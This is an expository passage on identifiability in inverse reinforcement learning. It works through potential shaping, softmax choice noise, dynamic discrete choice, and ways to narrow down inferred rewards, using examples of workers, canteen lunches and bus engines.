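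Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the inverse problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the costs that the controller was minimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is optimal. Let the reward $R(s)$ depend only on the state, let $a^*$ be the action the demonstrator takes in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the expected total reward from $s$ onwards if they carry on as observed. Their behaviour is optimal if, for every state $s$ and every other action $a$,

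$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a^*)\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The observed action must lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to. The derivation in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the current state's reward does not affect this comparison, because the demonstrator receives it whatever they do.

Suppose a worker lives in the North or the South and decides each year whether to stay or move. Moving is free and always succeeds, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A year in the North has reward $R_N$, and a year in the South has reward $R_S$. If the worker starts in the North, they move South at the first opportunity and stay there. Their total discounted reward is $R_S/(1-0.9)=10R_S$ starting from the South and $R_N+9R_S$ starting from the North. In both places, the worker's choice is optimal exactly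 when $10R_S\ge R_N+9R_S$, which simplifies to $R_S\ge R_N$. Even from a lifetime of these choices, the analyst can therefore learn only that a year in the South is at least as good for the worker as a year in the North.

The condition also holds if both rewards are zero. Every action is then equally good, so the all-zero reward function makes every possible behaviour optimal. If rewards can also depend on actions, a reward of 1 for whatever the worker does and 0 for anything else fits the behaviour just as well.

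Ng and Russell dealt with this by picking, from all the rewards that fit, the one that separates the observed behaviour most clearly from the alternatives. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, that gives $R_S=1$ and $R_N=0$. This choice is a tie-breaking rule, and the worker may prefer the South only slightly. *Offline Inverse RL*, by Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, describes a more recent approach that estimates the whole set of rewards that fit and leaves choosing one until later, much as bounds include every effect that the data allow.

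### Rewards that no optimal behaviour can tell apart

Some reward functions look very different but give the same advice in every situation. The table shows two for the worker.

| Town and action | Paid for living in the South | Paid for moving to the South |
|---|---|---|
| North, stay | 0 | 0 |
| North, move | 0 | 9 |
| South, stay | 1 | 0 |
| South, move | 1 | −9 |

Under the left-hand reward, the worker enjoys each year in the South, while under the right-hand one they enjoy arriving there and hate leaving, but get nothing from living there. Under either reward, moving now is worth 0.9 more than moving a year later when the worker is in the North, and staying is worth 0.9 more than leaving for a year when they are in the South.

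The right-hand column comes from the left-hand one by potential shaping. The analyst gives each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$. Here the potential is 10 for the South and 0 for the North, so the reward for moving south rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the reward for staying in the South falls by 10 − 9 = 1. Over a whole sequence of states the additions cancel, except for the first:

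$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Plans that start in the South all lose 10 and those that start in the North lose nothing, so the ranking of plans from each town stays the same.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that neither potential shaping nor multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes which behaviour is optimal. It also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change may lead to worse behaviour. In a known environment, many more reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour. For example, the worker would behave the same way whether a year in the South were worth 1 more than a year in the North or 1,000 more, even if moving reduced the reward by 0.5.

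### Assuming that choices are noisy

To learn the size of a preference, analysts usually assume that people sometimes take a worse option, and do so less often the worse it is. In the softmax model, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{k\,v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{k\,v(b)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=k\,\bigl(v(a)-v(b)\bigr).$$

The number $k$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $k=0$ they choose at random, and as $k$ grows they approach an optimal chooser. Suppose that in 1,110 lunches the customer has soup 1,000 times, salad 100 times and pasta 10 times. With $k=1$, soup is worth $\ln 10\approx2.3$ more than salad and $\ln 100\approx4.6$ more than pasta. The analyst now knows how the three options rank and how much more each is worth than the next.

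In a sequence of decisions, $v(a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this version the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time. Economists had already been using the same model under the name dynamic discrete choice, but they explained the noise as a random bonus for each option that the person sees and the analyst doesn't, such as a sudden craving for salad. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if these bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, the resulting choices match those of someone who maximises reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable, so no record of states and actions can distinguish the two explanations.

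The explanations differ on whether the customer made any mistakes. If random bonuses explain the salads, the customer chose optimally, based on something the records left out, as the doctors did when they asked about sensitive stomachs. Making the customer eat soup every day would then leave them worse off, whereas it would help them if the salads were mistakes.

### What noisy choices identify

Cao and colleagues work out exactly what an analyst can recover from noisy behaviour in a single environment. Let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, and suppose the analyst knows these probabilities, the transitions, $\gamma$ and $k$. Then for any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward function produces the behaviour and has $v$ as its value function:

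$$r(s,a)=\frac1k\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The behaviour determines the first term, and $v$ can be anything. The last two terms are potential shaping with $\Phi=-v$, so noise removes every ambiguity except shaping. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, there are $nm$ unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the behaviour determines only $n(m-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ remain free. For a one-off decision, $n$ is 1 and the free number is a constant added to every option's reward.

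Suppose the worker moves from the North in 90% of years and stays in the South in 90% of years, with $k=1$. Setting $v=0$ gives a reward of −0.1 for the usual action in either town and −2.3 for the unusual one. Under these rewards, the worker likes doing what they usually do and doesn't care where they live. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods implicitly set $v=0$, because they assume that the probability of a sequence of actions depends only on the sum of its rewards. This assumption treats the demonstrator as someone who ignores the future.

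If the analyst instead assumes that the reward depends only on the town, the free numbers must satisfy $0.9\,(v_S-v_N)=\ln 9$, and a year in the South is worth 2.44 more than a year in the North. The behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the 2.44 comes partly from the assumption. It also depends on the environment. If staying and moving had led to the same town, the analyst could not have learned from the worker's choices where the worker preferred to live.

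The theorem still applies to more elaborate estimation methods. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses least squares to select one reward from the family that fits, and describes it as a representative of that family, so the ambiguity remains. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from a learner's, and tries to separate the true reward from the shaping. According to Kang, even a perfectly trained version recovers only $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$. Turning that into a reward requires, among other things, that the reward depend only on the state and that the result of each action be certain. Records from several environments, or from a demonstrator who experiments, can narrow the family further.

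### Bus engines

Economists reached much the same result earlier. In 1987 John Rust modelled how a bus company decides when to replace its engines, and in 1994 he showed that models of this kind are in general not identified. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Magnac and Thesmar showed that the choices determine the rewards for all the other options only once the analyst has fixed the distribution of the random bonuses, the discount factor, and the present and future value of one reference option.

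For bus engines, the reference option is replacement. Suppose an engine is new or worn, a period of use always leaves it worn, and a replacement is ready for the next period. A manager replaces 1% of new engines and 50% of worn ones. Let $k=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and set the reward for replacing to zero in both states. Cao and colleagues' formula then gives

$$v(s)=0.9\,v(\text{new})-\ln\pi(\text{replace}\mid s),$$

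so $v(\text{new})=4.61/0.1=46.1$ and $v(\text{worn})=41.4+0.7=42.1$. Putting these back into the formula, running a new engine for a period is worth 8.1 more than replacing it, and running a worn one is worth 3.5 more.

With a discount factor of zero, the same record gives 4.6 and 0. A manager who replaces half the worn engines is indifferent overall between replacing a worn engine and running it. If the manager ignores the future, the two options must be equally good right now, but if the manager cares about the future, running the engine must be better right now by enough to offset the later benefits of replacing it. Magnac and Thesmar cite a proof by Manski that for any model with a forward-looking chooser, there is a model with a short-sighted one that fits equally well, so we can't infer the discount factor from the choices either.

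Kang calls setting the reward for replacement to zero a normalisation, because it doesn't limit the behaviour the model can describe. But 8.1 and 3.5 are the manager's true rewards only if replacing a new engine costs as much as replacing a worn one. If the company can sell the new one second-hand, the true rewards are different, and the record would look the same.

### The information is in the errors

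If a canteen offers only soup and salad, and soup is worth 0.5 more, a customer with $k=10$ picks soup with odds of $e^5\approx148$ to 1, and a customer with $k=20$ does so with odds of $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ to 1. The second customer would probably eat a thousand lunches without choosing salad. From a thousand soups in a row, an analyst who knew that $k=20$ could conclude with 95% confidence that soup is better by at least 0.29, but couldn't tell whether the gap was 0.5 or 50.

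The standard error of a gap estimated from $N$ choices is roughly $1/\sqrt{N k^2 p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the worse option. The table shows how many choices bring the standard error down to 0.01 when the gap is 0.5 and the analyst knows $k$.

| $k$ | Odds of the better option | Share of worse choices | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 38% | 43,000 |
| 5 | 12 to 1 | 7.6% | 5,700 |
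| 10 | 148 to 1 | 0.67% | 15,000 |
| 20 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.0045% | 550,000 |

The most informative demonstrator for a gap of this size picks the worse option about once in twelve choices. A much more careless demonstrator reveals little because noise hides the preference, and so does a much more careful one, because the record contains almost no errors to count.

Inferences from rare errors also depend most heavily on the model being right. Suppose the till records the wrong dish once in 1,000 lunches. For the customer with $k=20$, nearly all the recorded salads are then clerical mistakes. The odds against salad appear to be about 960 to 1, so the estimated gap falls from 0.5 to 0.34, and a longer record does not correct it.

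Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the typical error. They measure a mistake by how much it worsens the fit to the demonstrations, so a large mistake about a gap that the demonstrator almost never gets wrong counts for little.

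These calculations take $k$ as known, but choices depend only on $k$ multiplied by the values. Doubling every value and halving $k$ leaves every probability unchanged. A customer who has soup ten times as often as salad may care a lot and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose carefully. The ratio of two gaps in value doesn't depend on $k$. In the record of 1,110 lunches, the gap between soup and pasta is twice the gap between soup and salad. But the analyst can't conclude that one customer cares more about lunch than another without assuming that both are equally careful.

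### When the ambiguity matters

An analyst may not need the exact reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a test that compares the data with the purpose. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a demonstrator with reward $R$ would produce in unlimited quantity, and let $g(R)$ be what the analyst wants to compute from the reward, such as the best action in some new situation. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

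$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

This applies the idea of identification to whatever the analyst will do with the reward. It works for any kind of data, including people's comparisons of two courses of action.

The noisy record is enough to advise another worker with the same tastes in the same two towns, because every reward that fits it recommends the same moves. But it doesn't determine how much to compensate a worker whose employer transfers them once from the South to the North, and who may then move back as usual. The transfer leaves the worker 2.44 worse off if the reward depends only on the town, but no worse off under the version with $v=0$, which makes the two towns equally good places to start from.

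A reward that fits perfectly can also make the wrong action optimal when the environment changes. Suppose a flood closes the road south, and anyone who sets out spends 1 on petrol and ends up back in the North. Under the reward for living in the South, the worker should stay at home. The reward in the right-hand column of the table gives 9 for the action "move" in the North, so under it the worker should set out every year for a net 8, despite never arriving.

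The analyst would avoid this mistake by assigning the 9 to arriving rather than to setting out. But while the road was open, everyone who set out arrived, so nobody can tell from the record which of the two earned the reward. Skalse and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of ambiguity. Changing the rewards for an action's possible results leaves the record the same as long as their average stays the same, and the reward for a result that never happens can be any number. If a flood then makes such a result common, the analyst's conclusions will depend on that arbitrary number.

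Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns fitted to people's past decisions change when a government changes its policy, because people adapt. To predict how they will adapt, the analyst needs to know their actual rewards, and a reward that only reproduces the old decisions may not be enough.

Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. If the demonstrator's choice probabilities don't determine the answer, no algorithm that uses only those probabilities can find it.

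### Separating aims from errors

So far we have assumed a particular link between what people want and what they do, either perfect optimisation or softmax noise with a known $k$. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the analyst has to learn that link too. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if $p(R)$ is the observed behaviour.

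Any reward function fits the observed behaviour when paired with some planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. At least four kinds of explanation therefore fit a customer who always has soup.

| Aim | Planner |
|---|---|
| Wants soup | Picks the best option |
| Wants nothing | Has soup by reflex |
| Wants to do whatever they in fact do | Picks the best option |
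| Wants to avoid soup above all | Picks the worst option |

The last row is an example of a general rule. If $p$ and $R$ fit, so do $-R$ and a planner that treats any reward as $p$ would treat its negative. In the softmax model for a single choice, this means reversing the signs of both $k$ and the values, which leaves $k\,v(a)$ unchanged. Assuming that $k$ is positive rules out the customer who hates soup, but the lunches provide no evidence for that assumption.

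This ambiguity is more serious than potential shaping. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the analyst knows the person's behaviour perfectly, and argue that watching the person in many more tasks may not help. A machine trying to serve someone whose reward could be anything also has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible.

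When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. With a few extra lines, any such program can also produce the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the second and third rows of the table need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest explanations available. A realistic account has to describe the person's biases and aims separately, which they argue takes a longer program. The reversed version of that account adds only two minus signs. The argument depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account is a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong present this part of their case as semi-formal.

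One reply is to supply the planner by writing a model of human biases into the system by hand, as Rohin Shah suggests in an introduction to Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* (2018). The model would be incomplete, but better than assuming that people are optimal, and its designers could improve it as they noticed failures.

Steinhardt explains why an incomplete model can do more damage than one might expect, using the example of an analyst who infers the value of drinks from purchases but has no record of the weather. Suppose half the days are warm, and customers buy cold drinks 90% of the time on warm days and 10% of the time on cool ones. Cold drinks then make up half of all sales, so the analyst, using a softmax model without the weather, would conclude that customers are indifferent, which is false every day. More data would only make the analyst more confident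 in this conclusion. Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions in many different situations, including ones that haven't occurred. A heatwave would expose the error about drinks, but not a reversed pair, which predicts the same purchases as the original in any weather.

Mindermann and Armstrong cite work by Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the immediate future. Their method can do this because it considers only a short list of planners, none of which is perverse. Another proposal treats apparent biases as the best use of limited brainpower in the environments where humans evolved. Mindermann and Armstrong object that it assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for, which they consider plainly false. A third method studies people on tasks where the analyst already knows the reward,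 learns how they plan, and applies that planner to tasks where the reward is unknown. It works to the extent that people make the same kinds of mistake in both sets of tasks.

Each of these replies relies on an assumption that behaviour alone can't justify, and Mindermann and Armstrong accept that one is necessary. They call such an assumption normative because it defines what counts as a mistake. They are also fairly hopeful about finding good ones, since people constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree. When a chess player leaves the queen undefended and loses it, almost every spectator concludes that the player blundered, although the moves are equally consistent with wanting to lose.

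## Getting evidence that narrows down the reward

Another year of lunch records for the canteen customer who always has soup would reveal nothing new. But if the canteen runs out of soup, a single lunch shows whether the customer prefers salad or pasta. Whoever designs the data collection can make the usual choice unavailable on purpose. They can also observe people who are still learning what each option is worth or who choose badly to a known degree, or they can ask questions.

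### Change the environment

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a walled grid that always takes a shortest path to one square, x, and stays there. Either only x carries a reward, or another square, y, carries a smaller one and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. An experimenter can separate these explanations by moving the walls. If x is now 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there, y must carry a reward.

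The new maze also shows how large that reward is. With a discount factor of 0.8, reaching y in 4 steps and staying there is better than reaching x in 11 and staying there only if y's reward is at least $0.8^7$, or 21%, of x's. If the agent still chose x when x was 10 steps away, y's reward would be at most $0.8^6$, or 26%, of x's. The experimenter can therefore learn the size of a preference without counting errors, which the agent never makes in these mazes.

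An experimenter who can decide where every action leads can use gambles instead of distances. Suppose the canteen customer likes soup best and pasta least. The canteen offers a choice between salad and a ticket that gives soup with probability $p$ and pasta otherwise. If the customer takes the salad at $p=0.4$ and the ticket at $p=0.6$, the value of salad lies between 40% and 60% of the way from the value of pasta to that of soup. Another offer at $p=0.5$ halves that interval.

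Amin and Singh turn this into a procedure for any number of states. The experimenter groups the states into pairs and lets the agent stay in one or switch to the other, which eliminates half of the candidates for the best state in each round. A similar process finds the worst state. The experimenter then offers the agent a gamble between the best and worst states in each of the other states at the same time, and adjusts the odds after each response. The number of environments needed to measure the rewards of $d$ states to within a fraction $\epsilon$ of their range grows only like $\log(d/\epsilon)$. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1%, about 20 environments are enough, though the experimenter must see what the agent does in all 100 states of each one.

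This procedure places every reward on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, which is the most that optimal behaviour can reveal. It assumes that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent maximises their expected value. A customer who dislikes gambling will take the salad too often, and so appear to like it more than they do.

Few experimenters have that much control. When the experimenter has a fixed list of possible environments, Amin and Singh propose always choosing the one that would rule out the most reward functions if the agent gave its least helpful response. This method needs at most about seven times as many environments as the best plan to rule out 99.9% of the volume of reward functions that the best plan could. In their simulations, one square of a grid had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of more than a thousand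 analyses of a single maze was off by more than 5 on its worst square.

More feedback from one environment can't always replace a second environment. Suppose a delivery driver cares about minutes and tolls, and every route in one city crosses exactly one toll bridge. The routes differ only in minutes, so neither the driver's choices nor their opinions about other routes can reveal how much they mind a toll. Their choices in another city with a toll-free route could reveal it.

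Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. Let $\Phi(\xi)$ list the total minutes, tolls and other features of a route $\xi$, and let $w$ hold the driver's weights for them. Feedback about two routes depends only on

$$w^{\top}\bigl(\Phi(\xi_1)-\Phi(\xi_2)\bigr).$$

If routes in another environment differ in a way that no combination of the differences between routes in this one can reproduce, some wrong $w$ fits all the feedback this environment could provide but fails in the other. A designer can check for this from the maps alone, before collecting any data.

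### Two environments and a noisy chooser

When people choose noisily, as in the softmax model, observing them in two environments can be enough to identify the whole reward function up to a constant. Cao and colleagues show that observing people with different discount factors can also be enough. In the example of the worker who moves between the North and the South, suppose a "residence reward" pays 1 for each year in the South, while a "moving reward" pays 9 for moving south and −9 for moving north. With $k=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, a worker in the North moves in 71% of years under either reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the worker moves in 62% of years under the residence reward and 99% under the moving reward.

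This comparison works only if the worker's choices are noisy, because an optimal worker with either discount factor would move south and stay there under both rewards. The flood that closes the road south would distinguish the rewards even for an optimal worker, because the worker would keep setting out only under the moving reward.

In general, the ambiguity remains only if the same change to the reward can go unnoticed in both environments. A change goes unnoticed in one environment if it is a form of potential shaping there. Let $T$ and $\gamma$ be the transition probabilities and discount factor in one environment, and $\tilde T$ and $\tilde\gamma$ those in the other. The designer looks for functions $u$ and $\tilde u$ of the state that satisfy

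$$u(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s')=\tilde u(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde u(s')$$

for every state and action. If at least one of the two functions is constant in every solution, the two environments are sufficient. This check requires no behavioural data either.

Passing the check doesn't guarantee a precise answer. If the two workers had discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the less patient one would move in 71% of years under the residence reward and 73% under the moving reward. An analyst would need about 2,000 choices to separate those predictions by two standard errors. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated behaviour can have large effects when the environments are too similar. The analyst must also know both discount factors and $k$, and the two workers must have the same reward function.

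A deadline can make the second worker unnecessary. Suppose the worker will retire abroad after this year, so it no longer matters where they end up. The residence reward then gives them no reason to move or stay, so they move half the time. Under the moving reward they almost always move, to collect the 9. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which behaviour up to a known deadline identifies the reward up to a constant. The reward must be the same every year, and the analyst must know the value of whatever follows the deadline. The analyst also needs to watch many runs up to the deadline, while without a deadline one long record can be enough.

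### Watch the demonstrator learn

In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked whether an analyst could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is possible for some learners who choose among separate options. In the paper's "inverse bandit problem", the analyst sees which option the learner tries each time but not the reward it gives. A learner usually rejects a bad option quickly and a nearly good one slowly, so the timing contains information about how much the options differ in reward.

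An elimination learner tries every remaining option in turn and drops one when its average result falls too far behind the leader's. Suppose the learner will make $T$ decisions in total, and let

$$C(n)=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}.$$

In the standard version, the learner drops an option after $n$ trials if its average is at least $2C(n)$ below the best average. The gap has only just reached that threshold when the learner drops the option, so the analyst can estimate the true gap as $2C(n)$. With 100,000 decisions, an option dropped after 9,210 trials is worse than the best by about 0.10, and one dropped after 2,303 by about 0.20.

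A learner that uses upper confidence bounds never drops an option for good. If its bonus is $C(n)$, the analyst looks for the last trial of the inferior option that came before a return to the best one. The two options' scores (average plus bonus) must have been almost equal around then, so the gap in averages was close to the difference between the bonuses:

$$\hat\Delta=C(n_{\text{inferior}})-C(n_{\text{best}}).$$

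If the learner had tried the inferior option 1,730 times and the best one 98,270 times, the bonuses would be 0.115 and 0.015, and the estimated gap would be their difference, 0.10. To turn gaps into rewards, the analyst must also know the best option's reward.

The estimates include the random error in the learner's results. In the elimination example, if the two options had success rates of 60% and 50% after 9,210 trials each, the learner's estimate of the gap would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and the analyst's estimate would have roughly the same error.

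Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any learner and any method of analysis. Let $N$ be the number of trials of an inferior option. If the success rates lie between 25% and 75%, then for every such problem there is another on which the learner might equally have been working, and on at least one of the two the analyst's expected error is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(1,\frac{1}{\sqrt{E[N]}}\right).$$

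For 564 trials, this limit is 0.26 percentage points, which is weak, since even an analyst who saw all 564 results would have a standard error of 2.1 points. The formula is more useful for its rate, which implies that halving the error requires at least about four times as many trials. The estimators for the two learners achieve this rate apart from a logarithmic factor. With two options, the squared error multiplied by the learner's regret is therefore roughly proportional to the gap between the options. The same was true of a shop that switched some decisions at random and recorded the results, but here the analyst benefits from the learner's experiments without seeing any results.

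Some good learners reveal almost nothing about how much the options differ in reward. An explore-then-commit learner tries options at random for a fixed period, then sticks with the one that did best. With two options and about 2,150 exploratory decisions out of 100,000, it tries each option about 1,075 times, whether their rewards differ by 1 point or 50. Although its regret still grows more slowly than the number of decisions, an analyst who sees only its actions learns which option looked better but not by how much.

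The analyst must also know which rule the learner used. An analyst who mistook the confidence-bound learner above for an elimination learner would convert its 1,730 trials into a gap of 0.23 instead of 0.10. A longer record would not correct this error. If the analyst knows the type of rule but not how large its bonuses are, all the estimated gaps are wrong by the same factor, but the analyst can still conclude that one option is twice as far from the best as another.

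Guo and colleagues tested their estimators in simulations based on two laboratory problems. In one, a confidence-bound learner searched for the charging protocol that made a battery last longest, with lifetimes drawn from distributions fitted to real tests and physical simulations. The estimated lifetimes of 20 protocols became more accurate as the record grew. For a protocol with a similar lifetime in hot and cold conditions, the estimate was more accurate in the cold. All the protocols lasted between 901 and 962 cycles in the cold, so the learner needed more trials to reject one that was nearly as good as the best.

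The other problem used data on 12,979 strains of fruit-fly cells, each with one gene switched off, to find genes that help influenza replicate. The error for one gene hardly depended on whether the learner was choosing among 100, 200 or 400 strains. The analyst knew the learner's algorithm in all these tests, and in the main battery tests the learner explored more than a standard one. This setup is a reasonable model of a laboratory whose software picks the next experiment. People also randomise when they explore, and Guo and colleagues leave learners that randomise to future work.

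### Use imperfect demonstrators

Suppose a colleague of the canteen customer has the same tastes but always has salad, and the analyst knows that this habit lowers their reward by at most 0.1 per lunch. Soup is then at most 0.1 better than salad. The optimal customer's choices could never give this upper limit on the difference.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend this reasoning to sequences of decisions, using several people of whom none is optimal. The analyst declares the largest loss $\epsilon_i$ that demonstrator $i$'s behaviour $\pi_i$ could involve, and keeps every reward function $r$ for which

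$$\max_{\pi}V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_i)\le\epsilon_i\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the total value of behaviour $\pi$ under $r$. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and is certain to shrink it if the new demonstrator does enough things that no earlier one did and has a small enough declared loss.

Kim and colleagues also prove that the set can come close to the right one even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. This requires that for every seriously wrong reward, there is a demonstrator who would lose more than their declared limit if that reward were true, and who is close to that limit under some correct reward. A limit far above a demonstrator's actual loss therefore rules out very little.

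The test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise took the long way round. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the best possible under the inferred reward, so lower is better. The comparison method assumes softmax noise and fits one reward to all the demonstrations together.

| Demonstrators | Declared limits | Softmax model |
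|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The softmax model tends to give a high reward to whatever people do often. Nineteen of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given shortcut, so adding more demonstrators barely helped.

A similar test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic tasks that required up to five tools. Each artificial demonstrator could use one tool and made dummy calls to the others. With one demonstrator, the model scored a correct answer higher than an answer with at most one error 64% of the time. With five demonstrators, this rose to 75%, while the softmax method averaged 32%.

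These results depend on how Kim and colleagues select a reward, as well as on the declared limits. A reward function that gives everything the same value satisfies every limit. From the remaining rewards, they therefore select the one that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline known to be worse.

The limits are hard to obtain. If the colleague loses 0.3 of reward on each salad but the analyst sets the limit at 0.1, the true reward is no longer in the set. The analyst can't measure the loss directly without knowing the reward they are trying to find, so the limit has to come from something else, such as an independent test of skill. When no such information exists, Kim and colleagues suggest treating the limits as settings and tightening them gradually while monitoring how well the inferred reward performs.

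A known bias can be more informative than either optimal behaviour or a limit on the loss. Suppose a student studies every evening. They might enjoy it, or they might find it unpleasant, with a value of −2, and do it for a later grade worth 6. A student who gives the future a weight of 0.9 would study in both cases, since the grade would be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 to them now, which outweighs the unpleasantness. A student who gives it a weight of only 0.2 would study if they enjoyed it, but not for the grade, which would be worth only 1.2 to them now. An analyst who knows the student is this short-sighted can tell the two motives apart by whether the student studies.

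The same evidence is harmful if the analyst is wrong about the bias. If the short-sighted student doesn't study, an analyst who knows that studying has a utility of −2 and assumes a weight of 0.9 will conclude that the student values the grade at less than 2.2. The student actually values it at 6 and might want help getting started.

### Ask questions, or let the demonstrator teach

An analyst can ask a worker who never leaves the South what they would do in the North. The answer fills a gap in the record, but even answers for every state describe behaviour in only one environment. Questions about the reward itself can narrow it down further. Amin and Singh mention methods from economics in which the analyst asks whether the reward for some action is at least a given amount. People can answer only if they know how to express their preferences in those units.

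Comparing two courses of action is often easier. A customer who always has soup can say whether they prefer salad to pasta. They can also say whether they would rather have soup one day and pasta the next, or salad on both. If the order doesn't matter and they choose soup and pasta, the gap in reward between soup and salad is at least as large as the gap between salad and pasta.

Larian and colleagues compare several kinds of feedback, assuming that people never make mistakes. With only five pieces of feedback in a small grid, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards the most, because each one shows that a route is better than every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow the possible rewards more than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops, because they can rank bad routes against each other and involve routes with different starting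 points.

The choice of questions also matters. When Larian and colleagues selected feedback at random in a grid with patches of lava, emergency stops led to better rewards than comparisons did. People stopped the agent just before it entered the lava, while two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

The paper's own method uses a teacher who already knows the reward. The teacher lists every constraint that feedback could provide, picks a few environments that together make all the constraints available, and then picks the feedback within them. In the tests with demonstrations, this took an average of 4.3 environments in ordinary grids and 5.5 in lava grids. The learned rewards led to zero regret in new ordinary grids and almost none in new lava grids. Random selection with the same amount of feedback left more regret. These results show how little feedback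 could be enough, but a teacher who can write the reward down could give it to the learner directly. Someone who can only recognize what they want when they see it can't choose examples this way.

The demonstrations in that study are optimal for the task, and the teacher only decides which ones to show. A teacher can communicate more by deliberately choosing worse options. Suppose the canteen customer knows that the analyst uses a softmax model with $k=1$ and wants to convey that soup is worth 2.3 more than salad. They can have salad once for every ten soups, since $\ln 10\approx2.3$. Each salad is worth 2.3 less to them than soup, and they choose it only to inform the analyst. This works only if the analyst uses the model the customer expects. An analyst who used $k=5$ would conclude that the gap was 0.46, and one who assumed every choice was optimal would conclude that soup and salad were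 equally good.

### Choosing a source of evidence

The four sources differ mainly in what an analyst must know before starting.

| Source | What the analyst must know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| New environments | Where each action leads; for noisy choosers, also $k$ and the discount factors | The environments differ only in ways that don't separate the remaining rewards |
| A learner | The learning rule and the order of the choices | The rule is not the one assumed, or ignores results when deciding how long to explore |
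| Imperfect demonstrators | A limit on each person's loss, or their exact bias | A limit that is too low excludes the true reward, and one that is too high excludes little |
| Questions and lessons | How the answers or examples relate to the reward | People answer inaccurately, or the analyst misreads a lesson as ordinary behaviour |

A company that wants to learn from its own automated experiments has the learning rule in its code, so a record of the learner's choices may be enough. A canteen doesn't know how its customers learn, but it can easily change the menu. All four sources require the reward to stay the same across environments, over time, between people, or between what someone does and what they say. A worker who loses a house in the flood may no longer want to live in the South, and their choices before and after the flood would then reflect different preferences.

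### When no more evidence is available

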